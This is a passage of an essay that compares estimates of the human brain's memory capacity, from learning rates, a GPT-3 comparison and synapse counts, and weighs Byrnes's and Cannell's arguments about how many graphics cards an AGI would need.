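Almost forty years later, Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, got a similarly small number from the speed of human behaviour. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, so the typist handles about 10 bits a second. In a memory contest called Speed Cards, the 2018 record holder studied a shuffled pack for 12.74 seconds and recalled its order after a five-minute wait. A pack has about $2^{226}$ possible orders, so the record holder memorised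 about 226 bits, at about 18 bits a second. Other activities in their survey range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects.

Someone who absorbed 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would collect about 30 billion bits, or just under 4 GB. Zheng and Meister add at most 0.8 GB for the genome, allowing two bits for each of its 3 billion bases, and arrive at about 5 GB. They intend this as a generous upper limit, since nobody takes in information around the clock for a century. At 50 bits a second, the top of their range, a century would yield about 20 GB.

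These rates cover only information that affects the task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, a typist who hits a key slightly harder produces the same text, so the extra force doesn't count. The brain might therefore store information that these measurements miss. The light receptors in one eye can deliver more than a billion bits a second. If the brain kept a ten-thousandth of that without the person noticing, it would accumulate about 40 TB in a century.

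Zheng and Meister doubt that unconscious learning adds much. They discuss kittens raised surrounded by vertical stripes, which partly rewired their visual cortex. Because the kittens could tilt their heads, they saw edges across a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Learning this perfectly would take $\log_2(180/40)$, or about 2 bits. The general statistics of a scene are much the same across the visual field, so there is little more to learn at each point. The example doesn't cover the much larger body of knowledge about what particular faces and rooms look like. But people recognise those consciously, so the measured rates for recognising objects should cover most of it.

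### Byrnes's comparison with GPT-3

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes bases his first estimate of 10 GB on GPT-3, whose weights take up 700 GB as 32-bit numbers. He guesses that engineers could compress it to 100 GB with little loss, and that it would still contain 100 times as much as any person knows about grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip, entomology and so on. One person's knowledge of this kind would then take up 1 GB. From brain scans and the effects of brain injuries, he judges that at least a tenth or so of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, mainly stores such knowledge. If the rest of the cortex stores information at the same density, the total is 10 GB.

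As a check, he notes that a person who permanently stored 100 bits a second for 25 years would also end up with 10 GB. He thinks that rate may be too high. It is ten times Zheng and Meister's figure and fifty times Landauer's.

Written as a formula, the comparison is

$$M = \frac{P \times b}{8 \times r \times s}$$

where $M$ is the person's stored information in bytes, $P$ is the number of weights in the model, $b$ is the number of bits of knowledge in each weight, $r$ is how many times as much the model knows as the person, and $s$ is the share of the cortex that stores such knowledge. Byrnes's numbers are 175 billion for $P$, 100 for $r$ and 0.1 for $s$. His 100 GB implies 4.6 bits for $b$.

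$b$ is an upper limit, because a weight that takes 4.6 bits in a compressed file can't hold more than 4.6 bits of knowledge. It could easily hold less, and at two bits per weight the estimate falls from 10 GB to 4.4 GB.

The guess about $r$ matters much more. If GPT-3 knew only ten times as much as a person, the estimate would be 100 GB, and if it knew no more than a person, it would be 1 TB. Byrnes says he is open to arguments that his guess is far off. He reports that Cannell found the factor of 100 implausible because humans are more capable than GPT-3. Byrnes replied that humans are more capable mostly because of other differences, such as how they learn, and that their biggest advantage is working out how to do things they don't yet know how to do.

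One reader objected that the comparison assumes its conclusion by taking for granted that a language model from 2022 already contains everything needed for human-level language. How much capacity that takes is the hardest part of the question. Repeating the calculation with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which is about three times the size of GPT-3, and keeping the other guesses unchanged gives a human total of 32 GB. If GPT-3 was too small to hold what a person knows about language, the true figure could be several times Byrnes's estimate.

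Byrnes replied by asking what the missing hundreds or thousands of gigabytes would hold. The obvious candidates are vision, speech and movement, which GPT-3 doesn't handle, but these would add only a few gigabytes, far too little to close the gap with the synapse counts. Existing models can recognise speech, produce it, divide images into objects or control a robot's motors at least decently, and he believes each would compress to under a gigabyte. His answer is weaker if the missing gigabytes hold knowledge that today's models lack and nobody has identified.

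The reader had no opinion on how much information a brain stores, but suggested that preparing it for use might greatly increase the amount of data. A book's index, for example, repeats information from the text and takes up extra pages so that people don't have to search the whole book. Byrnes thought that every example of such added data he could think of had some counterpart in language models or in other systems of less than a gigabyte.

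### Kim Peek and the revision to 100 GB

In June 2024, Byrnes revised his estimate to 100 GB or less after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, an American savant who reportedly memorised 9,000 books (12,000 in some accounts) almost word for word. The reader assumed a megabyte per book, or 9 GB of uncompressed text in total, and said tests had found Peek's recall to be above 95%.

Byrnes guessed that 9,000 books would compress to about 3 GB if Peek stored them as English, for instance as whole words instead of letters. But Peek also memorised telephone books, which compress less well. Byrnes couldn't rule out that Peek stored an image of every letter, including the smudges, so he was no longer confident that 10 GB would be enough.

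Peek's case is strong evidence that a brain can hold more than Landauer's 125 MB, but weaker evidence that it can hold more than 10 GB. At one bit per character, 9,000 books of a million characters each contain 9 billion bits, or 1.1 GB. Reading speeds in Zheng and Meister's survey range from 28 to 45 bits a second. At 40 bits a second, a book takes about seven hours, and all 9,000 take 21 years at eight hours a day. So Peek could have read them all at an ordinary speed. He was unusual in how little he forgot, since he would have kept about twenty times as much per second as the people in Landauer's experiments.

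To store 100 GB in 25 years, a person would have to retain about 1,000 bits every second, asleep or awake. Nothing in Zheng and Meister's survey comes near that rate. The revised figure therefore makes most sense as a safety margin, and Byrnes presents it as a weaker claim that is easier to defend.

It is also unclear whether an AGI would need a memory like Peek's. The reader who raised his case thought Peek drew few connections between the things he had read, and compared him to a database. A machine can keep 9,000 books on an ordinary disk and look things up in them.

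### Counting synapses

The high estimates multiply the number of synapses by what each one can hold. The brain has about 1e14 synapses, and at one byte each they would hold 100 TB.

A computer engineer who works on chips for running neural networks made a similar estimate in a comment on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. Assuming 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and one byte per connection, the engineer calculated that a brain model would need 68 TB of memory. The engineer also estimated that about 17 of Nvidia's H100s could do the arithmetic at their peak speed, and perhaps 48 could do it in practice. But 48 H100s have only 3,840 GB of memory, about 5% of what the model would need. The engineer concluded that it would take about 960 chips, costing $24 million for the chips alone. On these figures, memory capacity would be the limit, requiring 20 times as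 many chips as the arithmetic. The engineer later accepted that a good design probably wouldn't need that much memory.

The usual evidence for how much information a synapse can store comes from rats. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) used electron microscope images to reconstruct a piece of rat hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 thousandths of a millimetre. The hippocampus is a part of the brain that forms new memories. In a few places, the same nerve fibre formed two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses had the same history of signals, so any difference in their size, which closely tracks strength, would show how imprecisely the brain adjusts them.

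The team found ten such pairs and added seven from two other animals. The two synapses in a pair were nearly identical in size, with a typical variation of about 8%, while the largest synapses in the sample were 60 times the size of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues calculated that about 26 distinguishable sizes fit into that range. Storing one of 26 sizes takes $\log_2 26$, or 4.7 bits, so 1e14 synapses could hold 59 TB. Zheng and Meister round the bits up to five and give a total of about 50 TB, which they call a vast overestimate because it assumes that every combination of strengths would produce a working brain.

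The sample is small and comes from one region of a rat's brain. The size an electron microscope can measure also differs from the strength a neuron can detect. A synapse often fails to pass on a signal, so its strength can be detected only as an average over many signals. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse that responds to one signal in ten would need about 1,300 signals to reach the precision they observed, or nearly 22 minutes at one signal a second. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* draws the same distinction. Counting a synapse's possible states gives the capacity available to an ideal observer who can inspect it directly, but a brain can use only what its neurons can store and reliably retrieve.

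That paper also counts the information needed to specify where each synapse attaches. Choosing among $n$ possible targets takes $\log_2 n$ bits. If every synapse could attach to any of the brain's 1e11 neurons, this would add 37 bits per synapse and raise the total to about 520 TB. Nerve fibres reach only a small fraction of neurons, so the true addition must be much smaller.

Press coverage of the rat study gave larger figures. In the Kavli Foundation's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought*, Terry Sejnowski, one of the study's senior authors, puts the brain's capacity at "at least a petabyte", or 1,000 TB. Storing a petabyte at 4.7 bits per synapse would take 1.7e15 synapses, 17 times the usual count. According to Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*, the tenfold increase is relative to an older model with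 three sizes of synapse. Going from three sizes to 26 multiplies the number of sizes by about nine but only triples each synapse's capacity, from 1.6 bits to 4.7.

The popular figure of 2.5 petabytes for the brain's memory capacity goes back to Paul Reber, a psychologist at Northwestern University, who answered a reader's question in Scientific American's *What Is the Memory Capacity of the Human Brain?* (2010). His reasoning appears in Neatorama's *What is the Maximum Memory Capacity of the Human Brain?* (2010). He starts with a billion neurons that each form about 1,000 connections, or about a trillion in total. He argues that capacity grows exponentially to around 2.5 petabytes because each neuron helps with many memories, but he doesn't show how he calculated that number.

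Reber's estimate comes to 20,000 bits per connection, about 4,000 times what the rat synapses could hold. Combining neurons increases the number of possible patterns exponentially, but capacity in bits is the logarithm of that number. With 26 strengths each, $n$ synapses have $26^n$ possible patterns and hold $4.7n$ bits, so a trillion synapses would hold about 0.6 TB. Reber's neuron count is about a hundred times lower than the one Zheng and Meister use, which partly offsets the overestimate per connection. He warned that the brain's exact capacity is hard to calculate because no one knows how to measure the size of a memory.

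Some biologists doubt that synapses are the brain's only long-term store, or even its main one. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) collects evidence for this view. Most of the small spines that carry synapses in the hippocampus are replaced every two weeks, yet memories can last a lifetime. Fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Cook suggests that the machinery that reads a cell's DNA may store memories, though he calls parts of this idea speculation. If he is right, counting synapses is the wrong way to estimate how much the brain stores. Estimates based on what people learn would be unaffected, since they don't depend on where the brain keeps its information.

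The table below lists each estimate and the number of 24 GB RTX 4090s needed just to hold the data.

| Estimate | How it is derived | Size | RTX 4090s to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | Rates of learning and forgetting in memory experiments | about 0.1 GB | 1 |
| Zheng and Meister, what a brain needs | 10 bits a second for 100 years, plus the genome | about 5 GB | 1 |
| Byrnes, 2023 | Compressed GPT-3, divided by 100, then scaled up from a tenth of the cortex | 10 GB | 1 |
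| Byrnes, 2024 | The 2023 figure with a margin for cases like Peek's | up to 100 GB | up to 5 |
| 1e14 synapses, using the measurement by Bartol and colleagues | 4.7 bits per synapse | 59 TB | about 2,400 |
| The engineer's comment | 68 billion neurons, 1,000 connections each, one byte per connection | 68 TB | about 2,800 |
| Simple synapse count | 1e14 synapses at one byte each | 100 TB | about 4,200 |
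| Sejnowski, quoted by the Kavli Foundation | Press statement about the rat study | at least 1,000 TB | at least 42,000 |
| Reber, in Scientific American | A trillion connections and an unexplained multiplier | 2,500 TB | about 104,000 |

### Why the synapse counts are so much higher

The 59 TB from the rat measurements is about 600 times Byrnes's 100 GB and about 6,000 times his original 10 GB. If the 10 GB figure were right, the brain would use more than a thousand synapses to store each bit. Byrnes thinks this is plausible and offers several reasons.

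Vision provides the clearest example. The visual cortex has many small patches, each of which handles a small part of the field of view, and they all have to detect edges. A convolutional network, a type of image-recognition program, uses one set of weights to detect edges everywhere in a picture. Neurons can't share weights like this, so the brain needs a separate set of synapses for each patch, even if they all do the same thing. A synapse count includes every copy, but together the copies hold only as much information as one.

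The engineer objected that a chip would need the copies too, because each of its parallel processors must have the program at hand. That is true of the small caches beside the arithmetic units, but main memory needs only one copy. The chip can fetch a weight once and apply it at many positions in the image, much as it uses one read of a language model's weights for many users. Another reader pointed out that the retina is denser in some places than in others, so the brain's copies can't be exactly alike. The visual cortex is also only 18% of the neocortex, and Byrnes admits he has no equally neat explanation for the rest.

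Byrnes's broader explanation is that synapses calculate as well as store, so a fact needed in 1,000 calculations may take 1,000 synapses to represent. A conventional chip can keep the fact in one place and read it 1,000 times, which saves capacity but uses bandwidth. Byrnes also cites a model of neurons in which ten neighbouring synapses must fire together to have any effect, so the ten amount to one connection. He speculates that each connection might also be repeated across ten neighbouring columns of cells. Together these would account for a factor of 100, but he says he is unsure of the details.

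Protection against noise and damage may also use up synapses. Byrnes compares this to computer memory that stores each bit in three separate cells, each made of six transistors. Estimating its capacity by counting transistors would give a figure 18 times too high. AI_WAIFU, who commented on a draft of his essay, suggested that brains have far more connections than their information requires partly because neurons are noisy and sometimes die, and partly because extra connections help brains learn from less data. Chips need much less protection against noise and damage.

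Zheng and Meister doubt that noise explains why the brain has so many neurons. A single fibre in the optic nerve can signal the timing of an event to within a millisecond, and a single neuron in a monkey's cortex can tell two images apart as accurately as the whole monkey. They also find little sign that neurons are duplicated. In the primate retina, each point in the visual field has just one neuron of each type, and a small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a permanent blind area. This evidence is about whole neurons, mostly in the visual system, so it doesn't rule out redundancy among the synapses that store memories. Zheng and Meister say that a 50 TB capacity leaves plenty of room for massive redundancy.

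Cannell accepts that the amount of information is small, and wrote in a comment on Byrnes's essay that the brain's true information capacity is "probably much smaller than 1e14 bytes". He objects to using that figure to size a machine because he thinks a circuit that runs efficiently is never also a compact way to store information. Landauer, whose estimate is the lowest in the table, similarly speculated that people can recall facts flexibly and creatively because their brains have far more capacity than their memories require. If either of them is right, an AGI that knows no more than a person could still need much more than 100 GB of memory.

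## The argument that a small store of active beliefs is enough

Byrnes can accept that the brain uses far more synapses than its knowledge requires, because he doesn't think a chip has to copy them. On his view, nearly all thinking queries a compact *active belief store*, which holds what a person takes to be true and acts on. His case in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that a graphics card can read such a store fast enough comes down to five steps:

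1. Everything an adult has learned would take up about 10 GB after compression.
2. An RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 GB a second, so it can read the whole store 100 times a second.
3. A thought takes perhaps 0.3 seconds, so about 30 full readings fit into one thought.
4. Most knowledge lies dormant during any one thought. An item enters the calculation only if it was active a moment ago and is still in working memory, or if something active points to it.
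5. The card therefore has to read much less than the whole store for each thought, and its bandwidth is unlikely to be the limit.

Byrnes doesn't combine steps 2 and 3 himself. The 0.3 seconds is a guess from another part of the essay, where he compares the brain with GPT-3. He says he has no tight argument that 100 readings a second are enough, but thinks it very likely. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he repeated his guess that something like one gaming card could run an AGI, and said it could probably train one too.

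### How many readings a thought needs

Whether 30 readings are enough depends on how many steps of a thought must happen in sequence. Questions that arise at the same moment can share a reading, as users of a language model share one reading of its weights. A question that depends on the previous answer needs a new reading. So 30 readings allow 30 steps in sequence, and each step can draw on everything the person knows.

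Neurons are slow, which supports Byrnes's argument. In a comment on his essay, Cannell assumes that a simulated brain would update 100 times a second, which also comes to 30 steps in 0.3 seconds. At that pace, one card would have just enough bandwidth for a 10 GB store even if every step read all of it.

Language models are a less favorable comparison for this argument. A dense 10 GB model on an RTX 4090 can write about 100 tokens a second for one user, much faster than speech, but many models now reason at length in writing before they answer. If one wrote 20,000 tokens about a problem that takes a mathematician a minute, it would have to read its weights from memory 333 times a second to keep up, more than three times what the card can supply. Byrnes would probably reject the comparison, since he expects AGI to use a different, brain-like kind of algorithm that gets more done with less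 computing.

His 10 GB also leaves out what the system has to keep track of from moment to moment, such as the contents of working memory and the temporary traces that guide learning. He expects this to be comparatively small. He notes that the neocortex has only about 20 billion neurons, so a program could record something about each one, such as how long ago it last fired. At one byte per neuron, that would take 20 GB, which would not fit in the card's 24 GB alongside the 10 GB store. But Byrnes suspects that a program could treat each *minicolumn*, a group of about 100 neighbouring neurons, as a single unit, which would take only 0.2 GB at one byte per minicolumn.

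### The same arithmetic at 100 GB

When Byrnes raised his estimate of stored information to 100 GB or less, to allow for people with exceptional memories, he also changed the second and third steps. One card has enough bandwidth to read 100 GB ten times a second, or three times during a single thought. But holding 100 GB takes five cards, which together have five times the bandwidth.

| Store | RTX 4090s needed to hold it | Full readings a second | Full readings in 0.3 seconds |
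|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | 1 | 100 | 30 |
| 100 GB | 5 | 50 | 15 |

A 10 GB store fits on one card, so the owner would have to buy a second only if bandwidth ran short. A 100 GB store needs five cards to hold it, even though one card has enough bandwidth for a mind that needs ten readings a second, so capacity is the limit. Bandwidth would become the limit again only if the mind needed more than 50 readings a second.

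Byrnes says the change has little effect on his conclusions because he had already left plenty of room for error. That is true for bandwidth, since ten readings a second may still be enough, but he left much less room for capacity. The essay assumed a typical 16 GB of memory, which can hold 10 GB of knowledge but not 100 GB. One card would still be enough if the knowledge takes up less than about 20 GB, which the revised estimate allows. One card might also be enough if the PC could keep part of the store in slower memory outside the card. That works only for knowledge the system seldom needs, so at 100 GB the single-card estimate depends heavily on step 4.

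### Memory jogging

Byrnes supports step 4 with an invented conversation. Alice shows Bob a painting and asks whether it reminds him of anything. Nothing comes to mind until she mentions a silly drawing of him that she made in eighth grade, and then he sees the resemblance at once. If Bob's brain had been comparing the painting with everything he had ever seen, several times a second, he would have noticed the resemblance without her help. People need prompts like this, so Byrnes concludes that probably the overwhelming majority of what they know is dormant at any given time.

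Standing (1973), in *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, compared recall with recognition. He showed ten students 200 photographs for five seconds each, then gave them 40 minutes to write descriptions of as many as they could remember. They recalled about 52 on average, after a correction for lucky guesses. He then showed them pairs of photographs, one old and one new, and asked which they had seen. Their scores implied that they remembered about 175, so they had failed to recall more than 120 photographs that were in memory. Another group, who saw printed words instead, recalled about 25 and recognised about 135, a ratio of more than five to one, compared with about three to one for the photographs.

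However, failing to recall something doesn't prove that the brain never consulted it. A program could compare the painting with every picture in its memory and still reject the drawing because the resemblance was too weak. Alice's prompt tells Bob that he is looking for a drawing of himself from eighth grade, and the same search would succeed with those details. Memory jogging therefore fits both Byrnes's account and a full search that returns only close matches.

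Firing rates are more direct evidence. The brain's 1e14 synapses carry a total of 1e13 to 1e14 spikes a second, so the average synapse carries between one spike every ten seconds and one spike a second. During a 0.3-second thought, at most 3% of synapses carry a signal at the low rate, which Byrnes thinks more likely, and at most 30% at the high rate, so most are idle. A chip can benefit from this only if it can tell which parts of its store to skip without reading them first.

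### Finding an item without reading everything

Programmers solved the simplest version of this problem long ago with the *hash table*. The program puts a key, such as a person's name, through a formula that gives the location of the matching item. Finding the item usually takes one or two reads, however large the store is. But the key has to match exactly, so a painting that resembles a drawing wouldn't lead to the drawing.

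A *tree index* sorts items into branches, so that each read rules out a large share of those that remain. With two branches at each fork, finding one item among a billion takes about 30 reads. The search reads very little data, but each read depends on the result of the one before, so the waiting times add up. If each read takes a microsecond, a cautious round figure for a graphics card, the search takes 30 microseconds. At that rate, 10,000 searches can run one after another during a 0.3-second thought, and many more if some can run in parallel.

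Programs use *approximate nearest-neighbour search* to find items that are similar but not identical. They describe each item by a list of numbers, chosen so that similar items have similar lists. One common method sorts the items into groups in advance and records the average list for each group. The program then compares a new item's list with these averages and searches only the closest groups.

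Suppose a 100 GB store holds 100 million items of 1 KB each, in 10,000 groups of 10,000. The averages take up 10 MB and ten groups take up 100 MB, so a search that opens ten groups reads 110 MB, about a nine-hundredth of the store. At one card's bandwidth, that takes about 0.1 milliseconds, compared with 100 for a full reading. (If the items were only a few bytes each and scattered around, much of the bandwidth would go to waste, because memory delivers data in larger blocks.)

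The search is approximate because it misses anything in the groups it doesn't open. Bob's lapse could have the same cause. The painting would lead his search to groups of other paintings, while Alice's mention of eighth grade would lead it to the group that contains the drawing.

Reducing reads in this way requires more memory capacity, which is why Cannell says an efficient circuit is never compact. His example is a neural network that has learned to reproduce a three-dimensional scene. The network is very compact, but a program has to use all of it to work out what a single point looks like. Trees and hash tables can find the point in a few steps but take up far more memory.

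If Cannell is right, Byrnes can't assume both that the store takes up 10 GB and that the chip reads only a little of it. A chip might have to read all of a store compressed to 10 GB to get anything out of it. An RTX 4090 can do that 100 times a second, so the argument still holds at that size. A store that allows small reads would be larger, though neither of them says by how much. In the example above, the averages add only 10 MB to 100 GB. Keeping each item separately readable adds more, because it limits how far a program can compress what the items have in common. Mixture-of-experts language models skip most of their weights for each token and are still fairly compact, which suggests that the trade-off is milder than Cannell claims.

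### Recognising thousands of pictures

People are much better at recognising things than at recalling them, and this seems to count against dormancy. In his best-known experiment, Standing showed five students 10,000 photographs for five seconds each, at 2,000 a day. He then gave them 160 pairs, each with one old and one new photograph. On average they made 27.2 mistakes, so they were right 83% of the time. Someone who remembers nothing gets half the pairs right by luck, so for every mistake there was probably one lucky guess. Standing therefore counted each mistake twice when he estimated how many photographs they had retained:

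$$10{,}000 \times \frac{160 - 2\times 27.2}{160} = 6{,}600.$$

He found no sign of a ceiling. The more pictures he showed people, the more they retained, although the percentage fell.

In this experiment, the old and new photographs usually had little in common, so, as *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* points out, the students could have got by with a short verbal description of each. Brady, Konkle and colleagues made the choices harder in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (2008). They showed 14 people 2,500 objects for three seconds each over five and a half hours, then paired each tested object with an alternative. People chose correctly 92.5% of the time when the alternative was an unrelated object, 87.6% when it was another object of the same kind, and 87.2% when it was the same object in a different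 state or pose. A short description such as "a wedding" wouldn't have been enough to score that well on the last two.

The participants also had to report repeats as they watched. About one picture in eight was a repeat, with up to 1,023 other pictures between the two showings. People caught 96% of the repeats and wrongly reported only 1.3% of the new pictures. At the longest gap, about two hours, they caught about 80%. They had no reminders, and every few seconds they were checking a new picture against everything they had seen.

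Byrnes could reply that the picture itself is the prompt. Seeing it again could lead to the stored memory as a key leads to an item in a hash table. On this view, Bob needed more help because he saw something only similar. But recognition can't require an exact match. Standing, Conezio and Haber (1970), in *Perception and memory for pictures*, found that people who had seen 2,560 photographs recognised over 90% of them, and that reversing the pictures in the test made little difference. An index for human recognition would have to tolerate such changes, as approximate nearest-neighbour search can.

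Reaction times give some support to the idea of an index. Standing had four people learn between 5 and 160 pictures, then timed how quickly they could say whether a picture was one of them. The average rose only from 710 to 988 milliseconds. Going from 5 pictures to 10 added 135 milliseconds, or 27 for each extra picture. If people had searched the rest one by one at that speed, 160 pictures would have taken nearly five seconds. A tree index slows down roughly as Standing observed, because each doubling of the store adds only one step. But his participants also had a lifetime of other memories. If the brain consults all of them at once, another 155 pictures would hardly matter, so the experiment can't rule out a full reading of memory.

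A graphics card could do that full reading fast enough anyway. One RTX 4090 reads 10 GB in 10 milliseconds and five read 100 GB in 20 milliseconds, while people in these experiments took between 0.7 and 2.6 seconds to answer. Recognition memory is therefore a problem for step 4 but not for the first three steps. It matters for capacity because the system can't move knowledge to slower memory if it has to consult that knowledge at every glance.

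### A compact signal of familiarity

People can often tell that they have met someone before without remembering anything else about them. If recognition works like this, a small separate network could provide the feeling of familiarity while the full memories stay dormant. Androulidakis, Lulham and colleagues (2008), in *Computational models can replicate the capacity of human recognition memory*, explain why such a network can be small. A network of $N$ neurons has to produce about $N$ bits to recall an item, but only one bit to judge whether the item is familiar. The number of items it can recall is proportional to $N$, while the number it can recognise is proportional to $N^2$.

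In the simplest of their models, each picture is a pattern of $N$ values, all either +1 or −1. Each time the network sees a picture, it raises the weight between every two neurons whose values agree and lowers it between every two whose values differ. To test a picture, the program multiplies the two values in each pair of neurons by the weight between them and adds up the results. The total is usually high for a picture the network has seen and close to zero for a new one. After $P$ unrelated pictures, the chance of choosing the old one from a pair is

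$$\Phi\left(\frac{N}{2\sqrt{P}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. When $N = 2\sqrt{P}$, the chance is 84%, about the same as Standing's students achieved. The network then has $N^2 = 4P$ weights, or four for each picture.

Remembering 10,000 pictures would take 200 neurons and 40,000 weights. At one byte per weight, that is 40 KB, which an RTX 4090 can read in 40 nanoseconds. Seeing a new picture every waking second for 80 years would add up to about 1.7 billion pictures, which would need only about 7 GB. The chip has to read all the weights for each judgement, which would take 7 milliseconds. On a card with 24 GB, storing the weights would be a bigger constraint than the time needed to read them.

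Androulidakis and colleagues ran Standing's experiment on this model and two others. With 500 neurons and suitable starting weights, all three roughly reproduced the steady rise in the number of pictures retained. None matched its slope, because people's error rates rose much faster than the models' as the number of pictures grew. One explanation they discuss is that people also recollect some of the pictures. So a small network can have the capacity for the task, but the simulations don't show that people rely on one.

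Brady and colleagues tested people on a harder task than the one in the simulations. They write that people must store enough detail to tell the old picture from the alternative, whether they use familiarity or recollection. In the simulations, even the patterns designed to resemble one another agreed on only 52% of their values on average, when chance would give 50%. Two photographs of the same object in different poses would be far more alike, so a network would probably need more than four weights per picture to tell them apart.

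It might not need many more. Brady and colleagues calculated how long each picture's code would have to be if the codes were random and mistakes happened when two codes matched. Telling a picture from unrelated objects took 13.8 bits, and telling it from similar ones as well took 17.8 bits. At 17.8 bits each, all 2,500 pictures come to less than 6 KB. They warn that this isn't the true amount of visual information people store, because the codes work as addresses and don't describe what is in the pictures. But even if the true figure were 1,000 times higher, an RTX 4090 would read it all in about 6 microseconds.

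### What the algorithm would have to be like

Byrnes says only that dormant knowledge might reduce the bandwidth an AGI needs, because that depends on how people design an algorithm that doesn't exist yet. The brain is a limited guide to that design. He writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that the cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each, and that there are dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers do.

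For a 10 GB store, the argument requires very few assumptions about the algorithm. One card has enough bandwidth as long as the algorithm needs no more than 100 sequential steps a second, even if every step reads the whole store. Byrnes could therefore still be right about bandwidth if he is wrong about memory jogging.

For a 100 GB store on a single card, he must further assume that the algorithm keeps the beliefs it uses constantly apart from the knowledge it seldom needs, and can find that knowledge quickly without reading all of it. He expects this to be possible, partly because he guesses that the unlikely hypotheses a learning system keeps in reserve matter less than 1% of the time. He also assumes that programmers will understand the brain's methods well enough to rewrite them in a form that suits a chip. If they can only copy the brain's network connection by connection, the program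 will have no compact store to read.

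## The argument that a brain-like network outruns the chip's memory

Cannell expects an efficient AGI to resemble such a copy, with a network about as large as the brain's and most of its connections idle at any moment. In a comment on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he accepts that about 1e14 spikes pass through the brain's synapses each second, but calculates that running such a network would take the bandwidth of a hundred RTX 4090s.

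### How Cannell arrives at a hundred cards

Cannell's argument starts from the gap between how fast a graphics card computes and how fast it reads memory. The card can do about 1,000 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A brain avoids this gap by storing connection strengths where it uses them. On a graphics card, the gap is a problem only for programs that do few operations on each byte they fetch.

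Cards reach their rated speeds when they multiply one large table of numbers by another. If both tables have $N$ rows and $N$ columns, the multiplication takes about $2N^3$ operations, but the chip moves only about $3N^2$ numbers, because it reads two tables and writes one. It therefore does about $2N/3$ operations for each number it moves. For $N = 4{,}096$ that is more than 2,700, enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

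A single mind that thinks step by step gives the card a different workload, similar to that of a language model with one user. At each step, the card multiplies one list of $N$ activity values by an $N \times N$ table of connection strengths. This takes $2N^2$ operations and requires fetching $N^2$ strengths, so the card does two operations per strength however large the table is. At one byte per strength, an RTX 4090 would do about 2e12 operations a second, or 0.15% of its 8-bit rating.

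Beren (2023) describes the same mismatch in *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture*, crediting Cannell with much of the thinking. Moving a weight takes far more resources than doing arithmetic with it. Cannell allows roughly one byte of bandwidth per operation, so 1e14 synaptic events a second need roughly 1e14 bytes a second, about 100 times the 1e12 that one RTX 4090 supplies.

Sparse wiring makes a brain-like network harder to run on a graphics card. A neuron in the cortex connects to only some of the neurons near it, and Cannell estimates that a full table of possible local connections would be at least nine-tenths zeros. Graphics cards work best on full tables. If a programmer keeps the zeros, 1e14 synapses become 1e15 table entries, and at 100 updates a second the card has to do 1e17 operations a second, a thousand times Byrnes's figure. Cannell adds that the cerebellum would take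 even more computation because its wiring is sparser.

A hundred cards have enough bandwidth only if the program reads just the synapses that carry a signal. A program that read the full table at every update, as the figure of 1e17 operations assumes, would need 1e17 bytes a second, or about 100,000 cards. In principle, a program can skip the silent synapses by storing each neuron's outgoing connections side by side and fetching them only when that neuron fires. But it then has to record where each connection leads, which takes extra memory.

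Some evidence suggests that ordinary computers are bad at simulating the wiring of real nervous systems. Slides by Aimone report that simulations of small connectomes (maps of the connections in a nervous system) run 100 times faster on neuromorphic hardware, which keeps memory and calculation together as the brain does.

In his earlier essay *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell also estimates the energy needed to move the data. He assumes that a large graphics processor's memory is about 3 cm from its arithmetic units. Moving the 1e15 bits of a brain-sized network that far takes about 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts. The brain sends only its neurons' outputs over such distances, and it has about 10,000 times fewer neurons than connections.

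Byrnes replies that energy is too cheap to matter much. If a chip used 1,000 times the brain's 20 watts, the electricity would cost $2 an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. At the same price, Cannell's 300 kilowatts would cost $30 an hour, which is harder to dismiss. But that figure assumes the chip reads every synapse at every update. Moving only the 1e14 bytes a second that the hundred cards supply would take about 2.4 kilowatts, or 24 cents an hour.

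### Large circuits that are cheap to run

Byrnes replies to the hundred-card argument that the brain holds far less than 1e14 bytes of information. Cannell thinks the amount of information has little to do with how large the circuit must be, because he holds that an efficient circuit is never compact.

The network in his example, which stores a three-dimensional scene in its weights, is a *neural radiance field*, or NeRF. It uses all $N$ of its weights for every position in the scene, so the work per query grows in proportion to $N$. A tree lookup takes a number of steps proportional to $\log N$, and a hash table lookup takes a roughly constant number.

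As a hypothetical example, a grid that divides a room into 1,000 cells along each side has a billion cells. At four bytes per cell, it takes up 4 GB, and a program can look up any cell by reading four bytes. A network with a million one-byte weights would take up only 1 MB, a four-thousandth as much, but it would need about two million operations for each position.

Cannell calls such trade-offs "foundational and unavoidable" and sees the brain as another example. He says the brain's language areas and a language model compute mostly the same thing, and he cites experiments in which activity inside language models predicted activity in people's brains as they processed language. On his account, the brain has the large, sparse version of the circuit, while the language model has a dense version that is more compact but uses all its weights every time.

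Cannell had called the comparison uncontroversial, though he later said this was a bit tongue-in-cheek. Byrnes disagreed, and named several researchers who he thought would too. He imagined that the visual cortex was a convolutional network and that scientists had only invented fully connected ones. They would find similar features in similar layers and might well conclude that the cortex was fully connected. Many experiments would miss the discrepancies, such as how few examples the cortex needs to learn from. Similar activity is therefore weak evidence about how a circuit is built, and even weaker evidence about why the brain has so many synapses.

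### How steep the trade-off is

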